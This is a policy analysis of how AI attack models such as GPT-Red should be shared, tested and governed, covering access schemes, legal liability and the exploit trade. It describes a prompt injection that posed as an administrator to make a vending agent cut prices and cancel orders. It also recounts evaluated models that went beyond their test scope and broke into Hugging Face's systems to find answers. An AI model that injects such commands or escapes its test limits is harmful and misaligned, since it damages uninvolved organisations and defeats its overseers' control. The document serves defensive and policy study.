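Few figures on admissions are public. The clearest is that Glasswing includes roughly 200 organisations. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is slowing the Red Team reviews. Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it refuses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the checks stop many dangerous applicants or mostly delay legitimate ones.

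Neither scheme gives anyone the weights. Members query a model that the developer hosts, and a higher tier mainly means fewer refusals or a more specialised model. Anthropic also lets security firms apply for approval to use Claude on a client's behalf. The client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never sees the model's raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

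Anthropic has expanded access to Claude Mythos 5's results faster than access to the model itself. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that enterprise customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. In October the company began offering open-source projects free, regular scans. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged at the time that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws without yet reducing cyber risk enough. Sharing an attack model's output could have the same problem, because a developer that receives thousands of attacks still has to retrain its model and check that the product works as well as before.

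These schemes depend heavily on users' promises about what they will attack. Both companies limit members to systems they own or have permission to test, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That would help if an attack model were working directly on a live system, but it wouldn't stop a user from running an authorised test, copying a successful prompt injection and planting it on someone else's website.

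### Matching verified users to risk categories

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that refusals alone can't handle questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. A question about which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A safety system that sees only the question has to treat both the same way. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into several questions that each look ordinary.

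Wybitul proposes using information that is harder to fake, such as a confirmed job at a research institution. The system would work in three steps:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials each one requires.
2. A classifier checks whether the model's answer falls into one of those categories.
3. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials before allowing the answer.

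The first version would have only two levels. Users would need no verification for everyday content. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they would need an organisational email address and confirmation from their institution, and a third party would check both. If an unverified user's request clearly led to high-risk content, the system would refuse and explain which credential was missing. It would give borderline answers with extra logging and a later review, and it would answer verified users with logging in the background. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

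Developers tend to make a separate classifier smaller than the model it checks to keep responses fast, so it may misread text from the more capable model. Wybitul's more speculative proposal therefore builds the classifier into the model. Developers would add a small expert module and use gradient routing to train it only on examples from one risk category. A gate would learn to switch the module on when a response required that knowledge, which would trigger the credential check. Gradient routing has shown promise in smaller models, but Wybitul notes that this design still needs testing in large ones.

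The proposal doesn't suit a dedicated attack model very well, because almost everything the model writes belongs in the same risk category. A job at a recognised company also reveals little about whose system the user wants to attack. An engineer at Google has good reason to want attacks on Gemini, but that doesn't justify giving them attacks on Claude. The credential would have to connect the user to a particular target. The system could also restrict the attack's goal, for example by allowing only attempts to steal a dummy password, though a skilled user might be able to change it afterwards.

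Building attack skill into a gated module would also put that skill inside a model that the developer deploys, which OpenAI avoids by keeping GPT-Red separate. Anyone who stole the deployed model's weights would get the module too.

The framework works better for general models that people prompt to attack other models. Kritz and colleagues persuaded ten of twelve such models to act as attackers. A developer could make "writing attacks on other AI models" a risk category in its ordinary products and allow it for verified red-teamers. The red-teamers would no longer need to jailbreak the product to do their jobs, and the developer would know who was using it this way.

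### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when a lab should release a model that helps both attackers and defenders of software. The lab moves first by choosing a delay of *W* rounds, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If *W* is zero, both get the new model at once. The lab can also choose an embargo, which leaves both with the previous model.

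The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws, each taking one action per round. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then do damage in every remaining round. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also study it to learn what it fixed. Each step except shipping succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model. Users install a patch gradually over nine weekly rounds, which the team based on industry data.

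The lab chooses the delay that maximises its payoff:

*U* = *u* − *c* · *ℓ*

Here *u* is the defender's welfare, which falls with the damage from attacks and falls slightly with each action the defender takes. The lab loses *c* for each round of delay, and *ℓ* is the number of rounds it withholds the model from the attacker.

The head start matters because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. A step with success probability *κ* takes 1/*κ* rounds on average. Using the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and ignoring the route through a shipped patch, the averages for a single flaw are:

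| Player and model | Calculation | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender with Mythos Preview, until the patch ships | 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 | 10.2 |
| Attacker with Mythos Preview, until the exploit is ready | 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 | 7.1 |
| Attacker with Claude Opus 4.6, until the exploit is ready | 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 | 11.7 |

If the attacker and the defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is typically ready about three rounds before the patch ships, but the patch typically ships first if the attacker has only Opus 4.6.

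Improving both sides' models equally doesn't help the defender much. When Landolt and colleagues moved both players from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed. With two flaws, the best delay for Mythos Preview was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which brought the attack frequency back down to 0.27. As a real example of a head start, they cite Mozilla, which used early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, reportedly about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

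The best delay gets longer when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one, and shorter when delay costs the lab more. It also depends on how many flaws the defender has to fix. With one flaw instead of two, the best delay for Mythos Preview was 12 rounds. Slow patching also affects the best delay, because an attacker who is ready early can keep doing damage until users install the fix.

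The 168 days are only illustrative. The team chose the cost of delay from a range, since no public data exist, and estimated the success probabilities by giving GPT-5.1 benchmark results and having it play five security experts. The case for some delay is stronger, since early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations for each new model. But the team assumed in the game that the attacker can't get the new model during the delay, and outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it.

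Several of the game's assumptions change for GPT-Red. The defenders are mostly other AI developers, and they retrain their models instead of patching software. A company that hosts its own model can move many customers to the retrained version quickly, which would shorten the period of exposure. The maker of an open-weight model can't update copies people have downloaded, so some users may stay exposed indefinitely.

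Delay also costs OpenAI little, because it isn't trying to sell GPT-Red. When *c* is close to zero, the formula points towards the longest possible delay. This supports keeping the model from the public but not from other defenders, who benefit in the game when they have the new model and attackers don't.

Any argument for excluding them has to rest on the risk of leaks, which the game leaves out. If each outside organisation with access had a 2% chance of a leak in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five organisations and 98% with 200, roughly the number in Glasswing by June. This favours giving query access to very few developers, probably those whose models have the most users, and offering the others tests or results.

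The game also assumes that the lab cares about the defender's welfare. OpenAI competes with many of the developers who would benefit from GPT-Red, so it may value their welfare much less than its own. Landolt and colleagues leave differences among defenders and competition between labs to future work, but these are probably the most important parts of the problem for attack models.

### The dispute over narrow and broad access

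Supporters of narrow access want to keep a dangerous skill scarce. Nobody has shown a cheap way to build an attacker that matches GPT-Red on hard targets, and every outside account is another way for GPT-Red's output to leak. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it similarly argued that a broad release of its own models would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to permit legitimate work, and said it knew of no developer that had built them. Such safeguards would be even harder to build for an attack model, since a red-teamer and a criminal may ask it for the same text.

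Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, argues that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He drew this conclusion after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had stopped the activity and begun investigating with their own open models by the time OpenAI's staff made contact. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face considered its AI integral to this work. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme.

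The incident is good evidence that a company can need capable AI before any developer has approved it for special access. It is weaker evidence for sharing attack models, because Hugging Face needed to detect and investigate a break-in, and open models were good enough for that. The company also has a commercial interest in openness, though this doesn't make Delangue wrong.

A more persuasive argument for broad access concerns who would be excluded without it. Anthropic's evidence rules for Red Team Access list in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. A university research group doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. An in-house team needs proof of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A ten-person company that has just released an open-weight model may have neither. If OpenAI used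 similar rules for GPT-Red, it could exclude some of the developers with the fewest resources to defend their models.

Narrow access also benefits the owner commercially. GPT-Red makes OpenAI's own products more robust, and rivals can copy the published method only if they can afford to train their own attacker. OpenAI therefore has little incentive to look for a safe way to share the model, even if its safety reason for restricting access is sincere.

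Scarcity is a good argument against handing out GPT-Red's weights or offering unrestricted queries. It is a weaker argument against testing a developer's own product, because the developer would receive only attacks on that product. Withholding those tests also leaves small developers exposed to other attackers. Yin and colleagues have already released the code for a small attack model that broke recent frontier models, so anyone with modest resources can build something similar.

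Testing through OpenAI would still be unattractive to a large rival. Google, for example, would have to give a competitor access to an unreleased model, and OpenAI would learn the model's weaknesses before it went on sale. Many academics want to study how the attacker works, and they couldn't learn that from a list of successful attacks.

### A government institute or shared testing body

A holder that sells no AI models could test everyone's products without this conflict of interest. Government institutes already do some of this testing. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began red-teaming the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models and internal policy guidance. The British and American institutes have also received a large attack archive, the full set of attacks from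 the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues.

Independent organisations have also begun working inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on site, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The same arrangement could let academics study GPT-Red without its weights leaving OpenAI. OpenAI would still choose who got access, so the arrangement would be a poor way to settle complaints about favouritism.

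None of these bodies is known to hold a company's attack model. Giving one of them a copy of GPT-Red would create a second place someone could steal it from, and OpenAI would have to send each new version to keep the tests current. A government might also want the attacks for its intelligence agencies, which already buy software exploits, so the institute would need firm rules about which other parts of the government could see its results.

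Political control is another risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making such a process the long-term default. The US government still helps decide who gets access, because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with it. An American institute might be pressured to refuse tests for a Chinese developer such as Alibaba, even though businesses around the world run its open-weight models.

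A body run jointly by several governments would be less exposed to one country's politics, but more officials could claim a right to see the attacks. The body could reduce the danger by training its own small attack model, as Yin and colleagues did, instead of holding GPT-Red. This model might miss weaknesses that GPT-Red would find in a frontier model, but it could give a small developer a useful first test. For the hardest targets, OpenAI and the other developer could bring their models to a closed environment run by the testing body. The body would return the successful attacks only to the target's owner and delete both models' weights afterwards.

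## Using attack models against other organisations' systems

Unlike a test in a closed environment, a test on a live system can affect customers, suppliers and neighbours who may not know about it. An attack model can reach a live system in four ways. The system's owner may have agreed to a test, or the tester may attack through a public interface without asking. An attack developed on a stand-in, such as an open-weight model, may also work on another company's product. Finally, a test may go wrong and harm someone the tester never meant to involve.

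### When the owner agrees

GPT-Red's best-documented attack on a live system was against Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy, made by the company Andon Labs, chats with customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the 50-cent minimum, get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

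GPT-Red first practised in a simulation that closely matched the real machine and let it see what the simulated agent did. It then sent its finished attack, which posed as a message from a trusted administrator, to the live agent and achieved all three goals. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and Wallace and colleagues reported in July that new safeguards were being tested.

Practising in a simulation first is sensible because most of the failures then happen where they can't hurt anyone. The live run is still useful because it shows whether the attack works on the real system. But the announcement doesn't describe the terms of the test or state whether the customer whose order GPT-Red cancelled knew about it. This hardly matters for an office vending machine, but the same test on a pharmacy's ordering agent could leave someone without their medicine.

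An owner can consent only to its own losses. If the owner's AI agent sells a $100 item for 50 cents, the owner loses $99.50 and can accept that loss in advance. It can't consent on behalf of a customer whose order is cancelled or a supplier that ships goods nobody wants. To test whether the agent will break its rule on cancellations without harming a real customer, the tester can place an order from a second account and try to get the agent to cancel it.

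Alternatively, the owner's software can block the agent's attempt to cancel an order and record it. This is safer, but the tester won't learn whether a later check, such as a fraud filter, would have stopped the cancellation. For tests of data theft, the owner should plant invented records for the attack model to steal, because deleting a real customer's address after an agent has sent it out doesn't undo the exposure.

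A tester may need permission from companies other than the agent's owner. Many agents run on one company's model and exchange messages through another company's service. The owner can't waive the rules these suppliers set for all their users, so a tester should ask which suppliers are involved before starting.

### Testing without permission

Yin and colleagues showed that ordinary customer access to a commercial chatbot is enough to train an attack model. However, the terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass the model's safeguards. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, and the developer can close the account or, in principle, sue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal flaws in their systems.

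Computer-misuse law is a separate matter and mainly concerns whether the tester had permission to access the computer. The table compares the most relevant offences in three countries.

| Law | What it forbids | How it might apply to an attack model |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information; knowingly sending code to cause damage | Using the model against someone else's system |
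| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making or supplying a program or data for use in a computer-misuse offence, or supplying it in the belief that such use is likely | Supplying the model, its harness or perhaps its attack archive, even if the supplier attacks nobody |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Making, obtaining or supplying a program whose purpose is an offence such as data espionage | Building or sharing a model for criminal use |

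The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably treats jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections differently. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account is using a permitted service in a prohibited way, which looks more like a breach of contract than a crime. Someone who plants text that makes a stranger's email agent forward private messages is obtaining information they had no right to reach, which is much closer to ordinary hacking.

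It also matters who accessed the system. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises a decision of 4 August about a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. Amazon had won a temporary order keeping the agent off its site. The appeals court lifted the order because the customer, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when the customer sends the agent there. A company that rents out an attack model might use the same argument if a customer misused it. However, the decision concerned only Amazon's chances of winning, and it would be little help to a company that ran the attack itself.

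The British and German offences cover tools as well as attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red to test its own models, so it lacks the criminal intention that section 3A requires for making a tool. Supplying one is riskier, because it is an offence to do so believing that the recipient is likely to misuse it. Checking users' identities and targets therefore gives a developer some legal protection as well as better security. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that a program isn't illegal just because criminals could use it, which helps anyone who builds a tool for defence. Both offences also depend on an underlying computer crime. If jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account isn't unauthorised access, a tool that does nothing else may fall outside them.

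In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. However, an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The two policies are compatible, but researchers who run an automated attacker against a live service now have more reason to make sure they can easily prove their good faith. Neither policy prevents a civil suit or an account ban.

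Britain is considering a legal defence for researchers in its reform of the 1990 Act. The Record quotes Jen Ellis, an independent government adviser, as saying that researchers had hoped for a safe harbour but that the proposal was "much narrower". Computer Weekly reports calls for a public-interest defence, on the grounds that the current law puts British researchers at risk of prosecution, a risk that hostile attackers ignore.

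### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. The idea comes from ordinary software security, where many companies make such promises to researchers who report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (the large general models behind most AI products) offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

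*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that such protection shield testers from both legal claims and the loss of their accounts, since a researcher without an account can't continue the work even if nobody sues. The protection should be conditional, and someone should be able to check afterwards whether the tester met the conditions. Without waiting for legislation, developers can publish permission to test, provide a channel for reporting a wide range of harms, and promise in a contract not to retaliate.

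In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to protect people who research their AI systems in good faith (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne based it on a similar 2022 text for ordinary software. In its guidance for the 2022 text, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and advises people to ask about borderline conduct before they begin. The AI text protects nobody until a company adopts it, and it is unclear which large AI developers, if any, have done so. Their permissions often apply to a particular exercise, such as Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 or Gray Swan's public contest.

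An early forum post, *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, suggests how a developer could permit attacks on its model with less risk. Users would register, and the developer would name harmless outputs that the model should never produce, such as stories about Victorian England. A tester who obtained one would have shown that the developer couldn't control the model, without generating anything dangerous. One commenter objected that this would divert effort from real threats to invented ones. The author replied that a developer able to prevent one kind of output is probably better placed to prevent others, but conceded that a company could cheat by filtering for the chosen subject. Filtering would also spoil a test in which an attack model tries to steal a dummy password, if the target's developer knew what the password looked like.

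Safe harbours written for human testers may not suit attack models. A person might send a few hundred messages in a week, while a program can send that many in minutes, slowing the service and setting off alarms. A developer that wants to allow automated testing should therefore state how many queries a tester may send, whether they may keep the results, and whether they may use them to train another attack model. If the terms don't address training, a permit for a small research project could end up allowing a tester to build something like Yin and colleagues' attacker.

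A developer can't use a safe harbour to authorise harm to its customers. OpenAI could let a researcher attack a test account in ChatGPT, but it couldn't let them hijack an agent that is reading someone else's email.

### Attacks that also work on someone else's model

A tester can develop attacks against an open-weight model on their own computer without accessing anyone else's system. Some of those attacks will also work on other companies' models, especially weaker ones. The American law largely does not apply to developing these attacks, because it concerns access. The tool offences could still apply if the tester supplied an attack to someone likely to misuse it.

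The vending-machine test shows why testing an attack on a simulation can still matter to the organisation that runs the real system. GPT-Red developed its attack in a simulation, and the attack then worked on the live machine. If OpenAI had stopped after the simulation, it would not have touched Vendy, but it would have held a working attack on it, and Vendy would have been just as vulnerable.

The case against a duty to warn is that the tester has done nothing to the other company and may not know that the attack works on its product. Checking would mean attacking the product, which is what the tester was trying to avoid. An attack on a popular open model might also affect hundreds of businesses, and the tester may not know who they are.

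These reasons limit the duty but don't remove it. A tester who keeps an attack creates a risk for anyone whose model it works on, because somebody could steal the attack. The duty to act on that risk should depend on how strong the evidence is. A single success on an old open model gives little reason to contact anyone. If the attack works on several current models from different makers, other developers' models are probably vulnerable too, and the tester should tell the developers most likely to be affected or ask them for permission to run a single check. Wallace and colleagues were in roughly this position with the fake chain-of-thought attack, which they say works reliably on a wide range of models.

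Testers have a stronger duty to warn the owner of a vulnerable product if they publish the attack, because criminals then don't need to steal it. Testers can't reasonably be held responsible for every system an attack might break. But a tester who has good evidence that the attack works on a particular product, and publishes it without telling the owner, can't justify this by saying they never accessed the product.

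### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models taking one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers. The models were running with reduced refusals, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish's legal analysis in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026).

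| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The models breach Hugging Face's systems |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
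| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

Hugging Face did not learn for nine days that OpenAI's models had attacked it, although the two companies were in contact during that time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the effects of the breach, unaware that its own models had caused it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel access credentials that OpenAI had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

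OpenAI could have noticed sooner. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious those signs were. The company also hadn't applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

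#### Outside review and repair

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done in OpenAI's own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour and published their findings separately. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners directly.

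Hugging Face fixed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It reported the incident to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because the logs were full of malicious code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model they could run themselves, and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

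#### Who paid

OpenAI paid for its own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that the investigation had used 3 million hours of chip time by early August, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. Some of that may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. OpenAI also delayed some of its training runs.

Hugging Face had to clean up its systems, and its costs aren't public. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to give Hugging Face's wider community $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. He was therefore asking for much more than the cost of repairs. By late July OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither request, and nothing obliged it to, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

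Two months later, on 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and it isn't asking for damages. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". In November, Delaware's Department of Justice served OpenAI with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

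#### Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm

The California suit relies partly on a state law, AB 316, which bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 only removes that defence, so the suit still depends on showing that OpenAI broke another law.

Federal law is less certain. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

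Their argument is weak on intent, because the provision they rely on requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, even though the resulting damage need only be reckless. Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI meant to keep its models inside a test environment. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to judge intent when the intruder is an AI system. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the 1990 Act, which was written long before anyone could carelessly release a system that breaks into computers by itself.

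#### What applies to attack models

The models in the Hugging Face incident were cyber-capable models, whereas an attack model mostly writes text. The harm comes from what the target does after reading that text. If someone has mistakenly connected the target to a real email account, a successful prompt injection will make the target send a real email, even if the attack model is perfectly contained. Testers therefore need to check the target's connections as carefully as the attacker's.

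Planted text can also outlast the test. An injection left on a public web page will work on any vulnerable agent that visits, including agents owned by companies the tester has never heard of. If the injection tells each agent to pass the message on, it could spread much as Morris's program did. GPT-Red can also write and run programs, so some of the risks of cyber-capable models apply to it directly.

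Victims may find a prompt injection harder to investigate than a software attack. Hugging Face's first problem was that commercial models refused to read the evidence. With a prompt injection, the model reading the logs could also follow the instructions in them. An attack model's owner should be ready to help victims investigate, since it knows what the attacks look like and how to handle them safely.

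An affected organisation may not notice the attack. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during testing, and two of the organisations hadn't detected the activity before Anthropic told them, according to Cohen and colleagues. A hijacked agent would probably be harder to spot, because it uses permissions that its owner gave it. The tester therefore has to look for unintended effects itself rather than wait for a complaint.

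### What a sound authorisation contains

A written authorisation should settle these matters before anyone attacks a live system. The terms below are invented for a test like the one on Vendy.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Named targets | One vending agent, reached through one Slack channel; no other agents or channels |
| Limits | Five live attempts, $200 of purchases, and orders placed only by the testers |
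| Stop rule | Either company can halt the test at once; any effect on a real customer halts it automatically |
| Contact | One person at each company who is on call throughout the test |
| Record | Who approved the test, which safeguards were off, each message sent and each action the agent took |
| Repair | The testers restore prices and orders the same day, pay for losses and test the fix |

An authorisation that identifies the target only by name may not be precise enough. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. The authorisation should list the target's exact addresses and accounts, and someone should check that they belong to the company that gave permission.

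Limits on an attack model should cover what it can use as well as what it may attack. In a July cyber evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute told the models which networks to attack and which systems to leave alone. It also gave them internet access to download tools, but didn't say what else they could do online. The institute later found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and it considers the missing instruction a possible cause. Instructions can also fail, so software should enforce the limits wherever possible.

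A tight limit on live attempts barely hinders a tester who has already trained the attack model in a simulation. If an attack works on the live system half the time, and the attempts are independent, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. A tester who needs hundreds of live attempts probably doesn't have a good enough simulation.

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is a useful model for stopping a test. Under this rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A stop rule depends on someone noticing the problem. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it, but the evaluation had begun three days earlier.

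The contacts should know in advance which accounts and addresses the attacks will come from. Hugging Face and OpenAI were already talking on 16 July, and such a list might have let them identify the source that day. An outsider harmed by accident won't have the list, so the tester also needs a public contact address where anyone can report a problem and reach someone who can stop the test.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. They recommend this mainly as a defence against a charge of recklessness. The record is at least as useful to an outsider harmed by the model, who needs to know what it did and when. Companies can give the affected company the times, targets and actions straight away, without the text of the attacks.

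Repair includes fixing the flaw, but the tester also has to remove any planted text, reverse the agent's actions, tell the people affected and run the attack again after the owner has made changes. The agreement should also set out who pays, including for harm to people who didn't sign it. Hugging Face had no such agreement with OpenAI, and its chief executive had to negotiate in public after the damage was done.

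## What the trade in software exploits teaches

A written authorisation binds only the people who sign it. Governments and companies have traded software exploits for decades, usually under contracts that limit who may use them. Some of those exploits have still ended up with criminals. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of an attack model, so the exploit trade provides the longest record of what happens after the owner of a secret attack tool loses control of it.

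### Finders, brokers and buyers

The trade begins with a finder, who discovers a flaw in software and writes an exploit for it. Taking over a modern phone usually requires a chain of exploits. One gets the attacker's code running in the web browser, the next lets that code out of the browser's restricted area, and the last gives it control of the operating system. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to open a link or do anything else.

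Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the software's maker, often for a reward, or sell an exploit for it to a broker. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 study based partly on interviews with people in the trade, distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker usually buys a single exploit and sells it to a government, a spyware company or another broker. A reseller takes a finished product, sometimes rebrands it, and sells it with training and technical support.

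People in the trade told the Atlantic Council that each broker adds 10% to 15% to the price. If a finder sells an exploit for *P* and it then changes hands *n* more times at a markup of *m*, the last buyer pays:

*P* · (1 + *m*)^*n*

If each reseller adds 15%, a $1 million exploit costs about $1.52 million after three resales. By then its finder may not know who owns it. In 2021 Bangladesh bought surveillance technology that had gone from a reseller for the Predator spyware business to a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. Resellers can also supply customers that the original maker can't legally sell to or doesn't want to be seen selling to.

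Governments are the most important customers. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains why they buy exploits instead of writing their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants exploits it can use secretly for years, so it avoids risking them on minor targets. The FBI wants evidence for a trial and may have to explain in court how it obtained that evidence. The NSA therefore has little reason to share its best exploits with the FBI, and many smaller agencies lack the staff to write any. Private firms supply these agencies instead. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, puts the spyware market alone at more than 500 entities in over 40 countries.

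### Why secrecy sets the price

An exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker learns about the flaw and fixes it. Each use risks exposing the flaw, so buyers pay more to be the only user. Suppose each customer has an independent 5% chance of exposing an exploit in any month. The exploit would last 20 months on average with one customer and about seven with three. A dishonest broker can still profit by selling the same "exclusive" exploit to several customers, and the Atlantic Council's interviewees said that some do.

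TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* has the best recent price comparison, compiled from public price lists as of early 2026. TrendAI, a security company, runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the software's makers. Its Pwn2Own contests pay people who break into fully updated products. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, buys exploits for institutional clients and keeps them secret.

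| What the exploit does | Crowdfense's advertised price | Pwn2Own prize for a similar exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone with no click | $5 million to $7 million | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| Takes over an Android phone with no click | $5 million | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| Takes over a desktop computer through Chrome | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 |
| Gains higher privileges on Windows | $100,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 |
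| Runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | Not in the contest |
| Runs code on a common home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 |

TrendAI calculates that brokers pay 20 to 40 times as much as its contests for a phone exploit chain, and attributes the premium to secrecy. That overstates how much more a finder earns by keeping the chain secret, because Apple offers more than the contests do. Apple pays up to $2 million for the most serious chains, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Crowdfense, a broker, lists a price for an iPhone chain that is only about three times Apple's top award before bonuses.

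Advertised prices are also a poor guide to what sellers receive. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain, according to SecurityWeek. It paid Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, $1.3 million for eight exploit components, or roughly $160,000 each.

The price of an exploit also doesn't measure the harm it can do. Cheap exploits suit spies who don't mind losing them. TrendAI points out that attackers have used a single firewall exploit against hundreds of organisations, yet such exploits cost a small fraction of what a chain of phone exploits does.

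### How attack tools reached other users

#### EternalBlue

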